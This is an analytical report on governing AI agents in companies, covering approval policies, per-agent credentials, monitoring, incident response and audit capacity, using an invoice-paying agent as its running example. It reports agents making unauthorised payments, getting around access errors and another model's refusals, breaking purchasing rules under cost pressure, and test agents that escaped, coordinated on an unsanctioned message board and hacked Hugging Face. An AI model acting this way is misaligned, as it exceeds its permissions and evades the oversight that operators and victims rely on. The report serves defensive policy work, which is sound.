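If the model decides which cases need approval, the safeguard is only as good as the model's judgement. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, where every task had a safe solution. Without a policy on when to ask the user, the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made unauthorised transactions in 6.8 percent of cases, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 38.0 percent. Adding the policy to their instructions cut the rates to 4.3 and 7.4 percent, a reduction of only about a third for Astra but four-fifths for Sol. OpenAI made the tests deliberately difficult, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use. A payment service can avoid relying on the model's judgement by holding the money until a clerk responds, whether or not the agent asks for approval.

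Agents also sometimes try to get around barriers. When OpenAI gave its models tasks in which they ran into an access error or a content restriction, Sol tried to get around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. These were mostly low-stakes cases, without the system-level controls that would probably have stopped many of the attempts. In another test, after a second model refused a command as unsafe, Sol tried to evade the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent models to exceed the boundaries it is given.

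Ordinary business pressure can make an agent break a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a purchasing assistant choosing among five suppliers of printer toner. An environmental regulation in the assistant's instructions called for a certified supplier on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. Overall, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5 and 89.5 percent of the time.

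That range is hard to interpret because the experiments varied the wording of the rule, and one version said that certification wasn't mandatory. An agent that chose the cheaper supplier under that wording hardly broke a rule. The results are more informative for instructions that plainly required certified suppliers. When those instructions mentioned no penalty, ten of the 12 models complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for its Gemma 4. Five models stayed at 100 percent. The fine equalled the extra cost of complying, so with an audit unlikely, breaking the rule was cheaper on average, and some models apparently treated the fine as just another cost.

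Requests from managers to save money, news of what other firms were doing, and pressure from employees also produced large failures. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would keep following the rules. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and none was Astra or a Claude model, so the strongest current agents may do better. In 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it, so a clearer reminder might not have helped much.

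The company can enforce this rule without making the model more reliable, because its purchasing system can check whether a supplier holds the certificate and reject any order over $1,000 from one that doesn't. For many other rules, the company still depends on the model's judgement or a person's, because no simple program can decide whether a payment is "reasonable" or an email "misleading".

### What a company can rely on now

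| Guardrail | State in late 2026 | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on payees, amounts and access | Ready | Someone has to set them for each agent, and they cover only rules a program can check |
| Sandboxes | Ready for ordinary agents | Misconfiguration, and models skilled enough to find new flaws |
| Human approval of rare, high-risk actions | Ready | The clerk needs time and the original documents |
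| Human approval of everything | Partial | Attention declines as volume grows |
| Training and filters against planted text | Partial | Low failure rates on known attacks, uncertain rates on new ones |
| Separation of plans from untrusted text, as in CaMeL | Partial | Lost tasks, policies to write, and little routine use |
| A model that never obeys planted text | Unsolved | Instructions and data share one channel |

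By this reasoning, the invoice agent could be deployed now, with a supplier file it can't edit, payment caps, and a clerk handling new accounts. Better models would reduce the number of attacks that reach those limits. A general assistant that can see and do everything its user can is harder to make safe, because each limit that makes it safer also prevents some of the work people want it to do. Its safety still depends largely on the model resisting attacks that nobody has tried yet.

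Each company has to configure most of the ready guardrails for itself, so their existence is weak evidence of coverage. Buyers also lack an agreed way to specify the protection they want. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. It is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, but buyers can't yet use it to demand a particular level of protection.

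## Can a company identify, watch and stop its agents?

A payment service can enforce a limit on one agent only if it can tell that agent apart from the clerk and from other software. Often it can't, because whoever set up the agent gave it a person's account. The company then has trouble finding out what the agent did or stopping it.

### The clerk's password

Suppose the invoice agent logs in as the clerk, and $900 goes to the wrong supplier. The bank's record shows the clerk's account, the time and the amount. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, points out that such a log can't show whether the employee acted, the agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The clerk could therefore deny making the payment whether or not she made it. Financial and health records often have to rule out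 false denials, a property security specialists call non-repudiation.

Borrowed accounts also delay the detection of misuse. The six national cyber agencies that published guidance in May describe someone tricking an agent that has too much access into misusing that access. The agent acts under a trusted identity, so its log entries look legitimate, according to *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, a summary of the guidance by the software vendor Zuplo.

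The company can cut off the agent only by changing the clerk's password, which also locks out the clerk. Until then, the agent can do anything she can, including adding suppliers. NIST describes the same problem with agents that employees run on their own computers. These agents act under the employee's login, and the company struggles to keep a central register of them.

### A credential for each job

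The alternative is to register the agent under its own identity. When an invoice arrives, the agent's software proves that identity to an authorisation server and receives a token, a signed digital pass. The token might let agent 17, acting for the accounts department, pay one named supplier up to $1,000 within the next ten minutes. The payment service checks the token's signature, expiry time and limit, as well as the company's current policy, and then pays or refuses. It records the decision, which agent made the request, and on whose behalf.

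Most of the technology for this exists. NIST points companies to SPIFFE, a standard that gives running programs their own identities, and to OAuth 2.0, which uses tokens to grant access. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to a single payment, where an ordinary token might cover payments in general. Another, DPoP, ties the token to a secret key held by the agent, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

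Many agents instead carry an API key, a long-lived software password that anyone who has it can use. NIST warns that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief can use a copied key until someone revokes it, but can use a copied ten-minute token for ten minutes at most. An attacker who hijacks the agent itself can keep requesting new tokens, so the company has to revoke the agent's identity. After that, a payment service that checks the current policy before every action will refuse the next payment, while one that accepts any unexpired token may keep paying for up to ten minutes.

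A key is harder to revoke when another company issued it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity-security vendor, about a leak at OpenCode in October 2026. OpenCode told some users that their keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked. It said the leak affected 1.4 percent of users, and some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key could revoke it, at the account holder's request, and the account holder might not know about the leak.

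Checking each action also catches changes since the agent logged in. If the company blocks a supplier at noon, an agent that received its permissions at nine shouldn't be able to pay that supplier at one. When an agent reads data, the AWS and SANS guidance in Help Net Security recommends filtering records by the user's permissions before they reach the model, so the agent can't reveal a record the user couldn't open. But these checks enforce only the rules someone has written, so a policy that doesn't cover duplicate payments will let the agent pay a real supplier twice.

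Writing good permissions for agents is still difficult. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asks how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It also asks how to assess the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it. For example, a staff rota and a list of alarm tests may each be harmless, but together they could show when a building is empty and unprotected.

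### NIST's ten tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets that are NIST's fullest answer so far. They come from a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The project's February concept paper drew more than 600 responses.

The tenets start with accountability, according to Biometric Update. Each agent should have an identity separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and the company should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. This matters most when agents launch other agents. If the invoice agent starts a helper to translate a Portuguese invoice, the company should be able to trace the helper's actions through the invoice agent to a person. The helper should also have less authority than the invoice agent, since it doesn't need to make payments to translate.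 Developers of a specification called Transaction Tokens are working on ways to pass reduced authority along such chains.

NIST also wants an agent's access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and wants companies to keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions, for example by setting a payment limit outside the model. People should be involved when the stakes are higher, though NIST warned in August against asking them too often. Attackers have broken into accounts by sending login requests repeatedly until the victim approves one, and an agent that constantly asks for permission can get its user into the same habit of approving requests.

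The record of an agent's actions should be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can change it without leaving a sign. One way is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone changes entry 40, it will no longer match the fingerprint stored in entry 41.

NIST designed the tenets to work together, and the "confused deputy" attack shows why. In this attack, someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program that has permission to do it for them, as when a forger sends a fake invoice to an agent that can make payments. Biometric Update reports that stopping the attack requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. The invoice agent's token would show that it acts for the accounts department and would let it pay only known suppliers. The rules would sit in the payment service, where text in an invoice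 can't alter them, and the same request would always get the same answer. If the agent had its own identity but could pay anyone, the forged payment would still go through, although the company could trace it.

NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, similarly told NIST in March that the detailed control people expect from identity systems doesn't match what companies have put in place. For its project, NIST plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples, built from products already on the market. This suggests that much of the remaining work is making existing products fit together, at least inside a company.

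### Watching and stopping

A useful log of the invoice agent would contain the invoice, each tool call, the identity and token behind the call, and the payment service's decision. It should include refused calls too. An agent that has been refused three times when trying to add a supplier hasn't done any harm yet, but someone should find out why it keeps trying.

People can't read every command that agents issue. In BeyondTrust research cited by Lebanon24, coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests. That is roughly 45,700 commands a day, and reading a day's commands at five seconds each would take about 63 hours. Software therefore has to select which commands people review. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless commands, staff will get about 457 false alarms a day. Cutting that rate to 0.1 percent would leave about 46, but a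 less sensitive alarm usually misses more real problems.

The alarm also needs a record of normal behaviour. Security software designed for human users may raise a false alarm when a coding agent starts many processes at once. The guidance in Help Net Security recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the alarms, starting with the highest-risk agents. But those agents run for a month with poorly tuned alarms. The company can reduce this risk by letting the invoice agent only draft payments that month and having a clerk release them.

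Some failures look normal to security software. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a NIST workshop in May with more than 400 participants. Participants warned that monitoring networks, computers and logins may not catch prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. For example, a hijacked invoice agent calls the usual payment service with valid credentials, so only checking the payment against the purchase order or supplier file reveals the fraud. Participants also noted that an AI system may respond differently when investigators recreate the same conditions. The company therefore has to keep the original evidence. NIST's March report on monitoring AI systems after deployment recorded repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it (NIST, 2026).

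The longer a company takes to stop an agent, the more it can lose. If a hijacked agent sends a $1,000 payment every minute, the company loses about $5,000 in five minutes and $240,000 in four hours, unless a daily limit stops the payments first.

Help Net Security reports that the AWS and SANS guidance calls for containing an agent on four layers at once, including revoking credentials, suspending sessions and blocking outgoing traffic. Shutting down one computer may not be enough, because the agent may have access to several connected services. For the invoice agent, a sensible order is to revoke its payment credentials, stop the program, and then compare the bank's records with the accounts to find payments already under way. An automatic stop can also cause harm if a false alarm leaves suppliers unpaid. The alarm could withdraw only the agent's power to pay, so the agent can keep reading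 invoices while someone investigates.

### What security leaders report

Most large companies cannot quickly detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope actions, according to a survey that Cequence, an agent security vendor, commissioned from the research firm EMA. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 32.2 percent of the 202 respondents could do so automatically within minutes, while another 54.5 percent needed hours and manual work.

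The headline figure is that 65 percent of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and 29 percent had suffered measurable effects such as data exposure or financial loss. According to the press release in Global Security Mag, "another 36%" caught a near-miss before it caused damage. These can't be in addition to the 65 percent, because the two figures add up to more than 100. The numbers fit if 59 organisations suffered measurable effects and 72 caught the problem in time, which makes 131, or 65 percent of 202. On that reading, more than half of the organisations in the headline figure avoided measurable harm.

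Only 34.2 percent checked whether an agent had authority at the moment it acted. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. About 47 percent lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46 percent couldn't easily produce a complete record of what one agent had done in the past 30 days.

Some answers contradict each other. While 94 percent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7 percent gave agents least privilege. The same people answered both questions, so at least 61 percent expressed that confidence without following the practice that would justify it. Only 3 percent said their agents shared or inherited credentials, but NIST describes credential sharing as common. Security leaders may be reporting the official arrangement without knowing what employees have set up on their own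 computers.

The sample covers organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Even if EMA had chosen them at random, the 65 percent would have a margin of error of about 7 points with a sample of 202. Cequence also sells tools that check agents' actions as they happen, so the survey helps market its product. Zuplo cites a Kiteworks figure that 60 percent of organisations can't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. That figure is consistent with the survey, but Kiteworks is also a vendor with a similar interest.

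About 30 percent of agent pilots had stopped, and many of the abandoned agents still had working credentials and access to live systems. A simple remedy is to make credentials expire after a day, so that nobody has to remember to remove them.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented evidence on detection time comes from AI laboratories. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had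 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, a research model available only to its staff was mainly responsible.

The agents reached five customer datasets whose names and files suggest a link to hacking challenges and their solutions. They also read records of search queries but affected no other customer models or datasets, according to the account in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

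Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. It found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The delay is much longer if measured from when the behaviour first appeared. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, dates this to May, more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues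 to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't independently check the account of earlier signs. But OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings it had missed.

Even if every agent had its own identity, Hugging Face might not have known whom to call. OpenAI found that its agents had also used exposed credentials belonging to other organisations, and an agent using someone else's credential appears in the log as that person or company. Short-lived credentials would help more here, because fewer of the credentials an agent finds would still work.

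Other laboratories had incidents too, including the three intrusions by Claude models during Anthropic's hacking tests. In TechRadar, the co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga discusses a test incident at Meta and gives delays of 72 days for Anthropic, 84 days for a case involving Australia's Medicare portal, and about four months for a case at Google. Such delays can include both the time a developer takes to notice a breach and the time it takes to tell the victim. Better monitoring shortens only the time to notice.

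Most of these agents were in training or testing at laboratories, not deployed by ordinary companies. Developers often set them hacking tasks, sometimes with weaker safeguards than a released product has. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an invoice agent would break into another company's systems. They appear to be rare even in testing. The BeyondTrust article cites one laboratory that found six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, although the laboratory may have missed some.

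The incidents suggest that detection can be slow even for organisations with skilled staff and full access to their own models. A company without an inventory of its agents would probably be no quicker to detect a similar failure. It may notice ordinary mistakes sooner, because an unpaid supplier, for example, will usually complain. Even a company with no agents of its own can end up in Hugging Face's position, with someone else's agent in its systems.

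### The agencies' Key Practices

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary "Key Practices" for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

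The National Law Review explains that an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. It would be a control incident if the invoice agent gave itself the right to add suppliers in order to clear a backlog, but not if it paid a forger because of hidden text in an invoice. The definition separates failures of the agent's own judgement from attacks on it, and the two usually need different fixes.

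The practices fall into five phases. The last column applies them to the invoice agent, although the agencies wrote them mainly for laboratories.

| Phase | What the agencies recommend | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access, expect agents to find weaknesses, rehearse shutdown, and have senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts | Practise withdrawing its payment credentials |
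| Detect | Monitor the model, its software, the computer and the network, test the monitors, and plant decoys called canaries | Add a fake supplier that no legitimate payment would use |
| Respond | Stop affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke credentials, and preserve the evidence | Pause every agent with the same settings |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident | Replay the bad payment in a test account |
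| Report | Tell affected parties, meet legal duties, and share details with government voluntarily | Tell the bank, the supplier and the platform |

If a company that trains models penalises one for unauthorised actions that a monitor caught, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore recommend that these companies use recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make it harder to detect later.

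Mitiga's co-founder objects that the document omits outside victims and the identity layer. The objection about victims is only partly right, because the agencies tell operators to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with their investigators. But this helps victims only after the operator has noticed the incident, and Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Guidance for victims would have to explain how to recognise an unknown agent and whom to contact about it.

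The complaint about identity is weaker. The practices include least privilege and revoking credentials, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. BeyondTrust's expert even considers identity the strongest part of the document, though the document rarely uses the word. His objection to the definition of a control incident is stronger. During an incident, investigators can see which credentials the agent used but may not know whether an attacker instructed it. The company can revoke the credentials immediately and classify the incident later.

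The practices can also apply to companies that deploy agents, and a lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Guidance written for those companies is less advanced. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to develop guidance for incidents involving autonomous agents and to examine how logging should change.

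### What a company can buy

Vendors already sell most of these controls. IBM's product page, *Gestión de identidades con IA agéntica*, advertises a unique identity for each agent, access tokens with narrow permissions, a policy check on every tool call, signed logs and instant revocation of access. These are IBM's claims, and even a product with all five features can leave many of a company's agents uncovered.

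| Tool | Can a company use it now? | What still lacks an agreed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Yes, within the company | An identity that other companies and consumers' services can recognise |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Yes, with OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE | Passing reduced authority through a chain of agents |
| Check at each action | Yes, with policy engines such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent | Setting least privilege for open-ended work |
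| Protected logs | Yes | What a log of an agent's actions should contain |
| Monitoring | Yes, but the alarms need at least 30 days of data before tuning | Methods for detecting hijacking and changes in behaviour |
| Revocation and shutdown | Yes, for access the company controls | Stopping an agent across several companies' systems |

The invoice company could therefore give the agent its own identity now, in place of the clerk's password, and should do so before it lets the agent pay anyone. If the bank can't recognise that identity, it will see only a payment from the company, and only the company's log will record that an agent made it.

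## Who can audit agents, and how many audits could they do?

The invoice company's bank has only the company's account of what the agent's log contains. An audit would let the bank rely on someone else's account instead. But companies use "audited" to describe very different examinations, and several of these don't involve running the agent.

### What "audited" can mean

The most familiar audits cover general security. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, such as whether former employees lose their access. For an ISO 27001 certificate, a certification firm checks that the company has a working system for managing information security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes both as mature and widely adopted. These audits can reveal some problems with agents. For example, an auditor who examines a payment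 service may discover that an agent logs in with a clerk's password. But neither audit measures how often the agent acts on forged invoices.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, comes closer. It requires organisations to assess and treat AI risks through systematic impact assessments, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026). An auditor would look for an assessment of the invoice agent, a person responsible for it, and signs that the company acted on what it found. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not how well the agent performs, so a company with a mediocre agent and good records may find it easier to get than one with a good agent and poor records.

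AIUC-1 is the AI Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, which the company wants insurers to use when deciding whom to cover. One of the standard's controls is preventing leaks of personal data. An auditor can test this by trying to make the agent leak such data, so certification involves running the agent as well as reading documents.

Government institutes test models, usually before release and under voluntary agreements. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. In a deep audit, outsiders would also examine how the developer makes decisions, protects its models and uses its computers.

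| Type | What the auditor examines | Access | Who pays | Does anyone test the agent's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, ISO 27001 | Security controls | Documents, staff and system records | The company | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI risks | Policies, risk assessments and staff | The company | No, though the auditor may read the company's own test results |
| AIUC-1 | Controls on a particular agent | Records and the working agent | Usually the company that sells the agent | Yes |
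| Government testing | What a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold | The model, sometimes with its reasoning and internal documents | Taxpayers | The model's behaviour, but not that of each customer's agent |
| Deep audit of a developer | Models, computing hardware and governance | Confidential systems and records, depending on the level | Usually the developer or philanthropists | The developer's own systems, but not each customer's agent |

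The most useful examination for the bank would be an agent-specific one that tests the invoice agent as the company has set it up. If a software vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate for its invoice agent and a customer then lets the agent add suppliers, the auditor has not tested the agent as the customer uses it.

### From a named risk to a grade

Naming a risk is much easier than testing for it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, count at least 74 published lists of AI risks and say that almost all of them only name the risks. They use one example, the leaking of personal data, to show the steps that come after naming a risk.

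A tester puts an email address into the text a model is working with, then measures how often the model reveals it to someone else. An early version of GPT-4 revealed the address in 0 percent of attempts when the tester simply asked, 51 percent after one example of a model giving an address away, and 84 percent after three examples. Eticas converts each percentage to a severity from 0 to 5, here 1, 4 and 5, and grades the model on its worst result, so this model gets an E, the lowest grade.

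Averaging the three results would have given 45 percent and hidden that the model's refusals break down under light pressure. The severity thresholds also depend on how the leak happens. Eticas assigns the highest severity from 30 percent when the model reveals data it memorised in training, but from 60 percent when it reveals data a user supplied, because that user at least knew the data was there.

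The paper acknowledges that the numbers come from a published benchmark on a 2023 model, not from a client's system. It also lists leaks of one customer's data to another as a kind Eticas has no test for yet. That gap matters for a platform that runs invoice agents for thousands of companies.

Eticas publishes its list of established risks but keeps most of its thresholds private. This protects its business but prevents buyers from knowing whether a C from Eticas is better or worse than a C from a competitor.

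Eticas saves work by writing its definitions, tests and thresholds once for each class of system, adjusting them for a sector where necessary, and applying them to each client. An audit firm could reuse a collection of forged invoices in the same way, but it would still have to examine each company's supplier file, permissions and logs from scratch.

### AVERI and its four levels

Most work on deep audits concerns the developers of the most capable models. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to push for outside audits of these developers, Fortune (2026) reported. The Decoder puts AVERI's funding at $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute isn't trying to be an auditor itself, though it runs pilot projects.

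Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to express how much confidence an audit deserves. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels depend on early and significant investment.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | When the method might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
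| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, safety documents, decision records, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Everything, including the model's internal workings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

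A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could report reproducing the company's own tests and confirming that the company followed its release gate. Either audit would probably miss deliberate concealment, which only levels 3 and 4 aim to detect. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits.

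They want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor may test the flagship product but not a riskier internal version, or the company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Both problems can occur on a smaller scale with the invoice agent. For example, an employee might turn off approvals after the audit.

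Confidentiality is one obstacle to deeper audits. Developers don't want outsiders to copy their models, and auditors don't want developers to see the test questions and train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a solution that AVERI tried in August with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both parties approved the test software, and the hardware supplied proof that it was running only that software. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a sealed part of Google's computers. Google couldn't read the questions, AVERI couldn't copy the model, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

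In January, Brundage and colleagues could cite such tests only on small systems that no customer used, so the pilot was progress. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions. But these tests examined a model's answers to prompts. Testing an agent that uses tools would also require a simulated bank and email system inside the sealed environment, which is harder to arrange.

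*Frontier AI Auditing* says that an audit of a company that only deploys other companies' systems would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model, but it does not otherwise discuss such audits. This requirement seems right for anything that depends on the model's judgement, such as whether the agent notices a suspicious invoice. But an auditor can test a payment cap with the model switched off, so the requirement is too strong in that case.

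### Who could do the work

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time employees in total. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Brundage and colleagues gave no figure for CAISSI but described its resources as substantially smaller. All of these organisations may have grown since.

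Completed evaluations are harder to count than staff because most are done under confidential contracts. Developers sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and governments seldom publish detailed results. Only three of the 30 products in the Agent Index had documented third-party testing.

These evaluators also rarely get more than a few weeks for each job, and sometimes only days, usually with the same access as an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues list practical obstacles, including strict limits on the number of requests and developers who update the model partway through testing. Any of these can greatly shorten a planned three weeks of testing.

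Governments have some experience with agents. In July 2025, eight countries and the European Commission announced a joint exercise to evaluate them. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. But a public institute with perhaps 100 technical staff can't examine thousands of companies' invoice agents, and neither government has given its institute that job.

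Accounting and certification firms have far more people and already know how to inspect a company's records. They are moving into the market for AI audits. Five weeks after the White House announced an accord on AI audits, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at EY, advised company boards to oversee AI more actively. EY is a large accounting firm that sells assurance, and Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance.

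It is unclear how many accountants these firms could spare. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, reports a dispute within the profession over whether there is a shortage of financial auditors. Even if there is none, most accountants don't know how to write a hidden instruction that fools a model. But much of the audit of an invoice agent is work they already know, such as tracing payments to purchase orders and checking who can change the supplier file. A team of two accountants and one AI tester may be enough, which would make the shortage of AI testers less severe than if each team needed three.

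Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels and training academics who already have the technical skills. They warn that auditors may decline the riskiest systems because a lawsuit could cost far more than the fee. They suggest legal protection for good-faith audits, but only if the auditor follows good practice. Without that condition, the protection would mostly help careless auditors.

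### What laws and pledges require

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. There are few such developers, so the law creates demand for a small number of difficult audits. A company that uses a model to pay invoices is not a frontier developer, so it would not need an audit under the law.

California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. A register makes auditors easier to find and compare but doesn't increase their number. SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI systems. That would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but the certifying bodies would have needed staff from the same small pool of auditors.

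The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers six technology companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to keep controls on its models, have an internal team check them, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The accord is relevant to agents because the controls should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

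Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. An "external auditor or evaluator" could therefore spend a year inside a company or two weeks running a benchmark, and either would seem to satisfy the one-page accord. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, which gives them a large say in how they are audited.

Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators who stay for months could follow decisions as the company makes them, as in a level 3 audit, instead of reconstructing them later. How much they achieve will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish what they find. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. If each company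 took five, the ten would equal at least half of Apollo Research's staff in January.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the developers that sign it to get independent evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. This exception is sensible because a strict duty would encourage superficial evaluations when there are too few evaluators. But it also lets a shortage of evaluators weaken the requirement, even if the rules stay the same.

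Nearly all of this demand is for audits of developers, and money is unlikely to be the main constraint on those audits. If all six companies in the accord bought a level 2 audit every year, together they would pay at least about $6 million annually. A few specialist teams could do this many audits if developers gave them access. Companies that deploy agents face pressure for audits mainly from customers, banks and insurers.

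### How many auditors would agents need?

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose that 10,000 agent deployments need an audit each year, as would happen if 2,000 companies each had five agents that could move money or change important records. Suppose also that each audit takes six person-weeks, for example three people working for two weeks. The audits would then take 60,000 person-weeks a year. If each auditor works 46 weeks a year, that requires about 1,300 full-time auditors.

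If 300 specialist evaluators gave up all their other work, they could do 300 × 46 ÷ 6, or 2,300 audits a year. That would cover less than a quarter of the deployments and leave nobody to test the underlying models.

Auditing shared platforms would save a lot of this work. Suppose the 10,000 deployments run on 50 platforms and a thorough audit of each platform takes 60 person-weeks, or 3,000 in total. Auditors who can rely on the platform audit might then need only one person-week per deployment to check the company's permissions, limits and logs. The total would fall to 13,000 person-weeks, or about 280 auditors.

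Model updates push the number up again. If every platform changes its model three times a year and auditors repeat all their work each time, they do four rounds of audits instead of one:

| Full-time auditors needed | One round a year | Four rounds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six person-weeks for every deployment | About 1,300 | About 5,200 |
| 50 platform audits, then one person-week for each deployment | About 280 | About 1,130 |

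Four full rounds of audits would be wasteful, since a new model doesn't change who can edit the supplier file. If auditors repeated only the platform audits after each update, they would need 12,000 person-weeks for platforms and 10,000 for deployments, or about 480 auditors. But platform audits could miss a problem that an update causes only in one company's setup. The company could retest its own agent and send the auditor the results. This would take less work than a new audit, but the auditor would again have to rely partly on the company's word.

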